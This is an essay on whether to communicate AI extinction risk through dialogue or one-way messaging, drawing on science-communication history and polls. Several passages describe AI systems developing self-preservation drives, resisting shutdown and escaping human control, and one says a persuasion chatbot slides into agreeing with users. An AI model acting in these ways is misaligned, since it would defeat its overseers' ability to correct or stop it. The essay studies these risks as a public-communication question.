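# Dialogue or one-way information in communicating about AI and existential risk

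## What does it mean to treat communication about AI risk as a dialogue?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. Extinction is the extreme case. People who take the possibility seriously mostly agree that everyone else should hear about it, but they disagree on how. Some want experts to inform and warn the public, while others want a dialogue in which the public's questions and values shape what experts say and what governments decide.

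AI researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk. In 2023, 1,321 of them answered a survey question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%, as reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. Someone can expect future systems to be very capable and still put the risk near zero because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

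Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety research, and Field concludes that good communication should begin by teaching those concepts. The data support that conclusion only weakly, partly because only about one in ten of the people contacted replied. Someone who finds a danger implausible also has little reason to read about it, so the unfamiliarity could as easily be a result of the doubt as its cause. The most worried respondents knew slightly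 less about practical machine learning. Experts should supply information if that is mainly what doubters lack, but if the two camps expect different things of the technology, each may have something to learn from the other.

Public opinion is thought to matter because elected governments sometimes respond to it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that the effect depends on salience, or how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. When salience is low, lobbying and institutional habit determine policy. Campaigners have acted on a similar theory. Donors to the AI safety movement spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to get elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and advocates have now turned to social video (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI,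 told the newspaper of a "massive awareness gap with the public". Whatever their political influence, people who would bear a risk may also have a claim to help decide whether anyone takes it.

### The basic terms

In one-way communication, experts or campaigners choose the message and the audience receives it, as with a statement, book, advertisement or film. Experimenters usually study it as a static message, a fixed text or video that the audience can't reply to. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) defines such communication by the direction of information flow, from a sponsor (the body that commissions the exercise) to the public. If members of the public reply, the sponsor has no set procedure for handling what they say, beyond perhaps recording it.

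One-way communication often rests on the deficit model, which assumes that people doubt or ignore experts because they lack information, and that supplying it will change their minds. Wilson comes close to stating this assumption in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which says that advocates can shift public sentiment by spreading accessible and compelling information. Science communicators have spent decades trying to move away from the deficit model, but Hudson and Franklin (2023), in *Science Communications for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that the field never fully abandoned it, because people do respond to being told how a technology works. One-way campaigns can also work without assuming that people lack information, as when an advertisement is meant only to make people who already believe in the danger treat it as a higher priority.

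Dialogue is an exchange in which each side can change the other's views. This definition is demanding because it includes the experts' view of what the problem is. In interactive persuasion, one side tries to change the other's views without intending to change its own. Suppose a member of the public tells an AI researcher that she worries about a handful of companies deciding the future for everyone. A researcher engaged in interactive persuasion will try to steer the conversation from her worry to extinction. In a dialogue, the researcher might conclude that concentrated power belongs in the description of the danger, and might change later talks to include it.

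Rowe and Frewer reserve the term "public participation" for exchanges like this, in which discussion changes opinions among both the sponsors and the public. They place consultation between participation and one-way communication. In a consultation, such as an opinion poll, information flows from the public to the sponsor without any dialogue between them. A minister may well learn more from a poll, though, than from an evening of questions in a village hall.

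Public deliberation is organised discussion in which members of the public weigh evidence and arguments and reach considered judgements. Much of the discussion is among citizens, who consult experts when they need information. One form is the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they are briefed, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. Another is the citizens' assembly, in which organisers use a lottery to pick a group that mirrors a population, and the group hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. In mediation, a neutral third party structures an exchange between people who disagree. Mediation need not involve the general public, so two camps of AI researchers could also use it.

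### What the word "dialogue" runs together

People call an event a dialogue for at least three reasons: the participants took turns speaking, each side could influence the other, or the public had a share in the decision. These features often occur separately. A referendum lets the public decide without requiring anyone to talk to an expert, while two friends can change each other's minds about AI without having any say in what a government does.

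People often treat turn-taking as if it were all that dialogue involves, probably because it is easy to observe. Mutual influence is harder to see, because courteous listening looks much the same whether or not the listener is open to correction. One way to tell is to ask what the experts would do with an unexpected answer. Campaigners who hear that an analogy doesn't work and replace it with a better one have learned from their audience, but only about wording. Dialogue requires influence on content, meaning what the experts consider dangerous, how sure they are, or what they think anyone should do about it.

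Dialogue does not necessarily give participants a share in the decision. Under Rowe and Frewer's definition, an exercise counts as participation if information passes both ways, so a sponsor can run one in good faith and still make every decision itself.

| Case | Do people take turns? | Can each side change the other? | Does the public share in the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert open letter | No | No | No |
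| Lecture with questions | Yes, for part of the event | Possibly, but nothing in the format ensures it | No |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | Yes | No | No |
| Campaign's guide to talking with friends | Yes | The advice aims at influence in one direction | No |
| Citizens' assembly | Yes | Members can change one another; experts may or may not change | Only as far as the commissioning body commits itself |

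The best-known open letter on AI risk is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. It called for giving the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Readers could agree with it or criticize it in print, but the format gave them no way to change the text.

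A lecture with questions is harder to classify as dialogue or one-way information. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an evening at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience had the last 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues beforehand and put them to Soares, including the suggestion that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. So the event gave opposing arguments a hearing, and Soares could in principle have conceded something. However, only the audience was surveyed. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the risk rose by six percentage points. We don't know whether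 any question changed Soares's views, which an organiser interested in dialogue would have wanted to find out.

A persuasion chatbot can exchange any number of messages with a user while the influence still runs one way. In October 2025 Mikhail Samin announced such a chatbot in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post whose title uses a slang term for convincing someone that AI threatens human survival. Visitors type in their counterarguments and the chatbot answers them. One reader told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded rather than six, and should stop. The chatbot kept arguing for six. In the discussion below the post, one of its makers explained that the team was slightly more interested in what convinces people than in what they are curious about, at least once they are reading a reply. The same person rejected inviting visitors with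 "I care about your opinion", partly because it would be misleading. This approach fits the definition of interactive persuasion almost word for word. The makers do learn from users, since they record which arguments work on people of which age and profession, but they use the results to persuade later visitors more effectively. The chatbot also sometimes slides into agreeing with a user over a long conversation. Its makers regard this as a fault, and their own views don't change when the chatbot concedes a point.

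### Two guides to talking with friends

Campaigns also publish advice for supporters who want to talk about AI risk with people they know. Dialogue and persuasion are hardest to tell apart here, because good advice on persuading a friend includes listening a lot.

ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* teaches supporters to begin with topics that already matter to the other person and to link AI to familiar cases such as nuclear power or aircraft safety. For sceptics, it recommends a "bridging technique" in which the supporter acknowledges their point, builds a bridge to the core messages, and then communicates the key information. In the sample reply, the supporter says that the concern is understandable and then points out that the chief executives and developers of AI systems are themselves worried. That may be a good reason to take the risk seriously, but the reply would fit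 nearly any objection. Although the two people take turns speaking, the supporter's messages are settled before the sceptic says anything. A friend who doubts that AI systems will ever have goals of their own, for example, would be told that executives are worried but would hear no argument about goals.

Elsewhere in the same guide, ControlAI tells supporters to listen first, acknowledge uncertainty, present several viewpoints "when appropriate" and not claim to have all the answers. A supporter who followed this advice might have a real dialogue, but the parts of the guide that spell out what to say encourage persuasion.

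Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* goes further towards dialogue. It teaches readers to give "context, not scripts", on the grounds that people shut down when approached as potential converts, and to be open about expert disagreement and their own uncertainty. It also tells them to try to find out what the other person thinks, but its reason is more ambiguous: other people's concerns "may provide natural entry points to sharing your perspective". The Center suggests that a worry about unemployment is often a worry about losing control over one's life, which leads on to human disempowerment, and that a worry about bias may really be a worry that AI will not learn what people want it to learn. That will sometimes be right, but a man who says he is afraid of losing his job may mean just that, and in a dialogue he could say so and be taken at his word. The supporter would then have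 to consider whether unemployment deserves more attention than extinction, or at least more than it was getting. Neither organisation includes a step at which the supporter reconsiders the problem.

An independent campaigner's guide, *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat*, presents a polite form of the deficit model and makes its assumption explicit. It tells readers to assume that the other person is smart and doubts the danger because they are missing some fact or inference. Readers should listen carefully to find the gap, then fill it. If the conversation goes round in circles, they should ask whether they are wrong about the person or about the words they need. The guide does not raise the possibility at that point that they are wrong about AI, although elsewhere it insists on honesty and on retracting mistakes.

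None of this makes the guides dishonest or ineffective. People often persuade their friends, and experiments would be needed to show whether conversation persuades better than a leaflet. The guides are also written for only one of the two people in the conversation. Friends go on talking for years, and a supporter who set out to deliver the core messages may come to hold different views.

Members of a citizens' assembly argue mostly with each other, so the organisers' view has less influence on the conversation. Depending on the design, experts may give what amounts to a lecture, presenting for twenty minutes and taking questions before they leave, or they may stay and work through the members' objections, which opens their views to more challenge. An assembly normally makes recommendations rather than decisions. These are only advice unless the government that commissioned the assembly has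 promised to adopt them, or at least to answer each one in public, which gives the members some share in the outcome.

### Four ways to judge an approach

Communication about AI risk can succeed by changing beliefs, such as how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. It can also change behaviour, leading people to write to a representative, vote differently, give money or join a group. It can build trust, whether the public's in experts or experts' in the public, though trust is only worth having where the trusted party deserves it. Or it can lead to a legitimate decision, one that people have reason to accept because of how it was made, even if they would have chosen otherwise. An assembly might give a government a legitimate basis for a law without changing the beliefs of the millions who never heard of the assembly.

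Salience sits somewhere between belief and behaviour, and success in changing one can hide failure to change the other. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters held the belief but did not rank AI that highly, so roughly 2% did both. A campaign that had created all of that belief could report a large success from a before-and-after survey, even though few of the people it had convinced would be voting on the issue.

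The results depend heavily on how the pollster asks the question. That October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Respondents could call several goals important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Jain's respondents had to choose two issues, which is closer to the choice that voters and politicians face. Jain suspects that the danger will stay theoretical for most voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move very fast.

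## Why did science communication move from informing the public to dialogue?

Long before AI, scientists and officials argued about whether to inform the public or listen to it on nuclear power, food safety and vaccines. In the 1980s British scientists mostly wanted to inform people better, but by 2000 a committee of the British Parliament was telling them to hold a dialogue with the public. Conspicuous failures did more to change their minds than any measurement of how information affects opinion. The results of those measurements are more mixed, and on some points plain information does rather well.

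### The case for informing people

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, set the country's agenda for science communication with its 1985 report *The public understanding of science*. In it, a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer argued that wider understanding of science would make industry more competitive, improve public and private decisions, and enrich people's lives. They told scientists to learn to communicate with the public and "consider it your duty to do so".

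The report only partly fits the deficit model, though it is an obvious target for the model's critics. The Royal Society expected informed people to make better decisions, but it did not promise that they would agree with scientists, and it warned that understanding would not automatically produce a consensus. Bodmer's group came closer to the deficit model when discussing risk. They complained that some of the public seemed to demand nuclear plants free of any risk, and they blamed this largely on a mistaken belief that science can deliver absolute safety.

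They had little evidence that understanding science changes attitudes towards it, and they asked for research on the question. Their best evidence was an American survey from 1982. Among the fifth of respondents who were most interested in science and knew most about it, 90% thought the benefits of research had outweighed the harms, compared with 66% among the least attentive 60%. The deficit model predicts this gap, but people who already like science probably also learn more about it.

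In a later survey, more than a third of respondents believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, and 46% did not know whether DNA had to do with stars, rocks, computers or living things. Jane Gregory recounts that these results supported the Royal Society's recommendations, and that public understanding of science became government policy. The survey showed that many people knew little science, but not that this was why they distrusted scientists.

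### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria, in north-west England, and in north Wales. Restrictions in Scotland followed within days, and across the UK they covered more than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock. Officials said the ban would last three weeks, which farmers could tolerate because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August.

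*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the three weeks. Lambs excrete about half the caesium in their bodies every 12 days. Early samples of Cumbrian lamb contained 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), above the limit of 1,000. After three weeks, a lamb that started at 1,500 should have been down to about 450.

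The calculation was correct as long as the lambs ate no more caesium. Scientists assumed they wouldn't, because they relied on research into lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that grass can't take it up. But the hills are mostly acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and passes through the roots into new grass, so the lambs kept eating it. In July the government made the ban indefinite.

The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), drew on long interviews with Cumbrian hill farmers to explain what happened next. Scientists advised the farmers to hold on to their lambs because contamination would soon fall. Those who waited missed the period in which they had to sell to claim compensation. Farmers were also advised to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but hill farms have very little of it, and one farmer said that it would "be reduced to a desert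 in days".

The scientists also ran a field trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. They spread it at different concentrations on fenced plots, then compared the sheep from each plot with sheep on untreated land. The farmers pointed out that their animals were used to roaming open hillsides and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them but later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

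No leaflet could have prevented these mistakes, because the farmers had the missing knowledge. The mistake about peat was different, since nothing in the interviews suggests that the farmers knew how caesium behaves in acid soil. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known this and had warned the government at the time, but that the physical scientists who dominated official advice ignored them. If so, the government could have avoided its most expensive error by listening to a wider range of scientists, without consulting any farmers.

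Trust broke down over the source of the caesium. Many farmers suspected Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the nearby coast where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, when the site was called Windscale. Government scientists said the samples matched fallout from Chernobyl. They based this on the ratio between two forms of caesium, which rises as the material ages. The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical Sellafield waste.

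When the interviewers asked sceptical farmers why they didn't accept this, many of them talked about the secrecy that followed the 1957 fire. This was their answer, though the interviewers at first took it for a change of subject. The farmers could not check the ratio themselves, and the people vouching for it spoke for institutions that had kept things from them before. The same experts had also just been wrong twice, first in saying there would be no effects and then about the three weeks, and had never admitted it.

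Officials later acknowledged that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire at Sellafield. The scientists had therefore been wrong to rule out Sellafield as a source, although farmers who blamed it for all of the contamination were also mistaken.

The farmers also saw how untidy the measurements were. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test and the inspector retested them until only three failed. Sheep don't stand still while they are being measured, so the retesting may not have been improper, but official statements gave no hint of such difficulties. A farmers' union representative told the interviewers, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

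Wynne concluded that people judge scientific information as part of their relationship with whoever supplies it. His interviews make this convincing for Cumbria, but Cumbria was unusual, with a nuclear plant nearby and thirty years of grievances. The farmers were also specialists who knew more about hill sheep than anyone in the ministry, so their case doesn't show that people in general know something that experts have missed. In Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical reviewer of a book modelled on the study found only that local people struggled to understand science, rarely knew where to find reliable information and distrusted experts, though people can lack knowledge and still have good reason for distrust.

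The ban lasted 26 years. In that time the farmers came to trust scientists from a local research institute, some of whom stayed for days and talked openly about what they didn't know, but central government never regained their trust. In 1997 government-funded radiation experts discussed alternatives to the testing regime with farmers, conservation bodies and others, who rejected many of the options as impractical or harmful to the land. Nisbet, who worked on that project, thinks the process led to robust decisions and gave the farmers back some dignity. However, for twenty years it also overwhelmingly favoured keeping the controls. The controls ended after experts switched from asking how much caesium was in the meat to estimating the dose to the people eating it. The highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. After a public consultation, the Food Standards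 Agency lifted the last controls on 1 June 2012.

### From messages to exchange

American researchers were also losing faith in better messages. *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), a report by a National Research Council committee, defined risk communication as an "interactive process of exchange of information and opinion", in which a warning or a leaflet is only one part. The committee had been tempted to concentrate on message design, because so much of the controversy was about what particular messages said, but found this too limiting. Its definition left open whether an exchange changes more minds than a leaflet.

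In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1995) described how people in the field had learned this, often the hard way. At each stage, they believed they had only one more thing to do. Fischhoff had written a guide to risk controversies for the 1989 committee, and he called this essay a personal, even confessional, history.

| What communicators thought would be enough | Why it wasn't |
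|---|---|
| Get the numbers right | If the risk becomes an issue later, the earlier silence looks suspicious |
| Tell people the numbers | Raw figures seldom explain themselves |
| Explain the numbers | People may take honest uncertainty for evasion |
| Show that people have accepted similar risks | People weigh benefits as well as risks, and the comparisons often look self-serving |
| Show that it's a good deal | The appeal of a deal depends on its wording, so people suspect manipulation |
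| Treat people nicely | Good manners can look like an attempt to soften up opposition |
| Make people partners | Real conflicts of interest remain, and some people are getting a bad deal |

The last item on Fischhoff's list of stages is "all of the above". Each stage builds on the earlier ones without replacing them, so partners still need accurate numbers and a clear explanation. Fischhoff admits that his account is speculative, because nobody had documented the field's history systematically.

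His advice on writing messages falls between the two camps, because experts listen closely to the audience but still supply the facts. He recommends first finding out what the audience believes, then comparing it with what experts know, and only then writing a message that fills the gaps and corrects the errors. He also wants communicators to select the information that matters to the decision. In one analysis of an operation on an artery, only a few of the many possible side effects made a practical difference to whether a rational patient should have it. He says doctors should hide nothing, but should above all make sure that patients understand those few.

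Fischhoff disagreed with Bodmer's group about whether the public demands zero risk. He found the systematic evidence for this thin, and saw no reason for anyone to accept an avoidable risk that brings them no benefit. People can also accept all of an expert's facts and still reject the conclusion. Early research found that experts and laypeople could agree on how many people a technology kills in an average year but disagree about how risky it is. This may be because laypeople care more about the potential for catastrophe. Scientists can study how large a catastrophe might be, but how much weight to give it is a question of public policy that training in engineering doesn't settle.

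The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee brought these ideas into British politics with its report *Science and Society* in 2000. The inquiry followed rows over radioactive waste, mad cow disease, genetically modified food and cloning, as its chair, Lord Jenkin, recalled in *Science and Society* (2003), the record of a seminar held by Parliament's science office, POST. In a House of Lords debate (2001), he said the committee had found that people enjoyed popular science and recognised the benefits of technology, but many were sceptical of what scientists told them. The committee called this a "crisis of trust". It warned that people who respond negatively to experts may seem hostile to science when they are objecting to having a wider issue reduced to a scientific one.

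The committee therefore wanted scientists to listen to the public as well as inform it. Wynne was one of its two specialist advisers, which may help to explain why its view resembles his argument about the farmers. However, he later criticised institutions that use dialogue mainly to win back trust. *Citizen engagement in science and technology policy* (Irwin, 2001) also quotes a simpler point from the committee, that the public now expected "not merely to know what is going on, but to be consulted". This expectation would be a reason for dialogue even if dialogue changed nobody's opinion of scientists.

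### How much does information change?

If the simple deficit model were right, people who know more about science would view it much more favourably. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* by combining 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. After controlling for other differences between people, they found a correlation of about 0.08 between knowledge of scientific facts and favourable attitudes to science. Squaring that correlation shows that less than 1% of the variation in attitudes is associated with knowledge. The correlation varied little between countries but more between areas of science and technology.

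So knowledge is relevant to public attitudes, contrary to what some critics of the deficit model imply, but teaching textbook facts would not transform those attitudes. The correlation also can't show whether knowledge improves attitudes or better attitudes lead people to learn more. And a general science quiz may not predict how people would respond to learning something that bears directly on a decision.

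Sturgis and Allum had already defended a qualified deficit model in *Science in Society: Re-Evaluating the Deficit Model of Public Attitudes* (2004). Wynne's followers argued that facts mean little without an understanding of the institutions behind them. Sturgis and Allum tested this with a British survey that measured scientific knowledge and, as a rough stand-in for understanding how institutions work, political knowledge. People who knew more science were more favourable to it, and the link was stronger among those who also knew more about politics. This suggests that scientific facts do affect attitudes, but that their effect depends on what else a person knows.

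The strongest evidence that plain information can work comes from messages about the scientific consensus on climate change. About 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Many people think the share is lower, and telling them the figure in a single sentence can correct them. Advocates of this approach expect people who learn that scientists agree to become more confident that the problem is real, then more worried, and then more willing to support action.

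Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested the idea on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). They reported each effect as a difference between group averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the consensus message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how far scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the belief |
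| Worry | 0.05, with a margin of error that just includes zero |
| Support for public action | No direct increase |

An effect of 0.47 is large for one sentence. A typical person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of those who hadn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. For the largest change in climate beliefs, the equivalent figure is only 54%. The message corrected the misperception it addressed but barely changed what people believed about the climate, let alone what they wanted governments to do. A second version, which added that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis, was no more effective.

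The message worked better on people who were less familiar with it and had underestimated the consensus more, including people on the political right and people with less trust in climate scientists. This counts against taking the Cumbrian case to mean that information is useless without trust. The samples came from online panels and did not represent national populations, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. But the study is good evidence that telling people a relevant fact can correct a false belief, even when they are wary of the experts.

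### Why the deficit model persists

The deficit model survives partly because its supporters can cite experiments like this one. Experts often know things that other people don't, and explaining those things sometimes helps.

One-way information also fits the way scientists work. Lord Jenkin told the House of Lords that few scientists had the training to communicate well with the public, and that some universities actively discouraged them from trying. The government accepted almost all of the committee's recommendations but refused to create separate funding to reward such work. A scientist can give a public lecture in an afternoon, but a dialogue takes much longer and is hardly worth holding unless someone has the authority to change the research or the policy in response.

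Old assumptions also appeared in the debate that celebrated the new approach. Lord Winston, who chaired the parent committee, praised the report and then argued that people's objections to science are often stronger before anyone has explained the issues clearly. His example was a recent vote on stem cell research. Members of both Houses had received many objections before the vote, but not one letter about the result afterwards. The stem cell debate may have reassured the objectors, but they may also have stopped writing because they had lost.

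A survey that Jenkin quoted in the same debate found that nine in ten scientists thought the public needed to know more about the social and ethical implications of research. Jenkin took this as a sign that scientists were ready to engage. It could also mean that many of them were applying the deficit model to ethics as well as facts, though their training gives them no special authority on ethics.

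Twenty years after the Lords report, experts warned that its recommendations were still being ignored, according to Research Professional News' *Twenty years after influential Lords report*. The Royal Society has since revisited Bodmer's report, forty years on, and found that public engagement had shifted dramatically towards dialogue but that many of the problems he described still felt relevant.

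### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Climate campaigners can quote a 97% consensus, but AI researchers' estimates of the risk are too far apart for any such figure. AI campaigners can truthfully say that many experts take the danger seriously, but that tells the audience much less about how large it is. Reporting the full range of estimates would be more honest, but Fischhoff writes that people who are used to confident experts can then conclude that scientists are completely confused, or that one scientist's guess is as good as another's. He saw this in the climate debate of the 1990s, even though the views of the most and least worried scientists overlapped a great deal. The most and least worried AI researchers are probably further apart.

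Human extinction also has no precedent. In Cumbria, officials said the restrictions on sheep would last three weeks, and three weeks later everyone could see they were wrong. Farmers could also watch the inspectors at work and compare successive official statements. Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction in that way before it matters. Fischhoff calls even the most sophisticated risk analyses "exercises in disciplined guesswork", and he was writing about industries that had some accidents to learn from. The public can still look at how accurate AI researchers' smaller predictions have been and at who stands to gain from what they say, but that is weaker evidence than radiation readings from the farmers' own sheep.

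It is also less clear who would have the kind of local knowledge the farmers had. Teachers and programmers know things about AI in their own work that its developers may well have missed, but hardly anyone has comparable experience of whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off. The case for listening to the public about extinction therefore has to rest more on values, such as how much risk is acceptable and for whose benefit, than on local knowledge.

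Finally, the experts in Cumbria were reassuring people who turned out to have good reason to worry, whereas campaigners about AI extinction are trying to alarm people who mostly have other priorities. The British government lost the farmers' trust for decades because of its false reassurance. Campaigners might lose trust in a similar way after a false alarm, but a false alarm would be harder to recognise, since they could always say that the catastrophe hadn't happened yet or that their warnings had prevented it.

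## What have one-way campaigns about AI extinction risk achieved?

People who worry about human extinction from AI have mostly warned the public through one-way communication, including a statement, a book, videos and news interviews. Experiments suggest that such messages can raise people's estimates of the danger, usually slightly, though an opposing argument may undo the effect. Many Americans now tell pollsters that AI could end humanity, but few of them treat the risk as a political priority. Nobody has worked out how much of their worry comes from the campaigns.

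### From the 2023 statement to the warnings of 2026

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 got its authority from the researchers and chief executives who signed it. Trippenbach and colleagues consider it the most successful attempt so far to win public and media attention for AI extinction risk. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when the statement came out, but barely changed that November, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are a rough measure of interest, but the data show little sign that the statement got the public interested in regulation.

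In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its message. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critical paper (El Louadi, 2025), groups the book with "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published the same year. El Louadi interprets both as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Accepting that claim requires much more of readers than the 2023 statement's call to treat the risk as a priority. Estimates of the risk did rise at the Harvard event on the book, but this result comes from a single audience on one evening.

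In 2026 campaigners turned to social video, but the warnings that reached the most people may have come from inside AI companies. The fullest account is a blog post, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. News organisations on both sides of the Atlantic covered it.

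Polls soon followed, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took one by Politico as a sign that most Americans were accepting the AI leaders' warnings. That may be true, but a single poll can't show it, because many of the same people could have been just as worried in August.

### Why some people rejected the statement

The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about the 2023 statement soon after it appeared. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. That is a good result for a statement about human extinction, but it doesn't show how many people already held this view before reading it.

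The organisation then surveyed 1,101 more people online and sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Some objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and many brought up climate change. Another 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. One respondent pointed out that 39 years had passed since they wrote a research paper about how AI would destroy humanity, in 1984.

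Some of the other answers fit the deficit model well. About 9% said that people would keep control of AI, often because they thought a program can only do what its programmers tell it to. One said they didn't understand why the computer couldn't simply be shut off. AI safety researchers have answers to that question, but they don't fit in a one-sentence statement. A longer article or a conversation might convey them.

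But facts about AI might not satisfy someone who thinks climate change is more urgent, since that person might accept everything the experts say about AI and still rank it second. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43% against 28%), so campaigners who expect young people to support them may have to argue about priorities first. David Moss, who wrote the analysis, warns that people don't always know why they hold a view, so answering the objection they give may not change their minds. Someone could also reject the statement's comparison and still want governments to reduce the risk.

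### A test of the arguments themselves

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts tested arguments for AI risk in what it called a "small and scrappy poll". *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds with about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the risk again.

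In the main round, 20% of the 500 participants (about 100 people) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If the arguments had no effect and people changed their estimates at random, a gap that wide would occur about one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates were already high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so a typical argument added very little.

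One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, like the others, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was third worst at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments, but third best on the "compelling" scale. One participant gave an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. A high rating for persuasiveness, which campaigners often rely on when they test slogans, may therefore be a poor guide to whether a message has changed anyone's mind.

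The appeal to expert opinion came last. This is surprising, because campaigners use it constantly and the 2023 statement consists of little else. A reader commenting on the post suggested a likely explanation. Participants were told that experts think there is a substantial chance of extinction, with 5% given as an example. Since half the participants had started at 11% or above, many of them were learning that experts were less worried than they were, and some may have lowered their estimates as a result. If so, the result suggests that an accurate figure can reduce concern among people who start with a higher one, not that appeals to expert opinion fail in general. That is still a problem for campaigners, because 5% was also the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

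The most successful arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people with bad aims, catastrophic tools and the speed of change. Arguments about dangerous new agents ranked lower. The order is uncertain because so few people read each argument, but it is consistent with later polling on what Americans fear.

### What happened when people saw counterarguments

AI Impacts began with a version of the survey that listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. This confused the researchers, because many of those who lowered their estimate also said the argument was fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in other rounds, estimates rose overall.

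The sample was tiny, but if people were equally likely to move either way, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in 80 tries. This is stronger statistical evidence than the small rise in the main round. But the researchers compared different rounds rather than randomly assigning the counterarguments within one, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

It isn't clear whether people became less worried because they found the counterarguments convincing or just because they saw that counterarguments existed. Another comment suggests testing this by printing a reply under each counterargument. If people were reacting only to the existence of an objection, the reply should cancel that effect and leave only the effect of the original argument.

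A campaign message may do worse in public, where opponents respond to it, than when it was tested on its own. But a drop in concern is not necessarily a failure. If the counterarguments were good, people whose concern fell after hearing them were better informed than people whose concern rose after hearing only one side. Any open exchange will bring out such objections, so an organiser who wants only to raise concern has a reason to avoid one.

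### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

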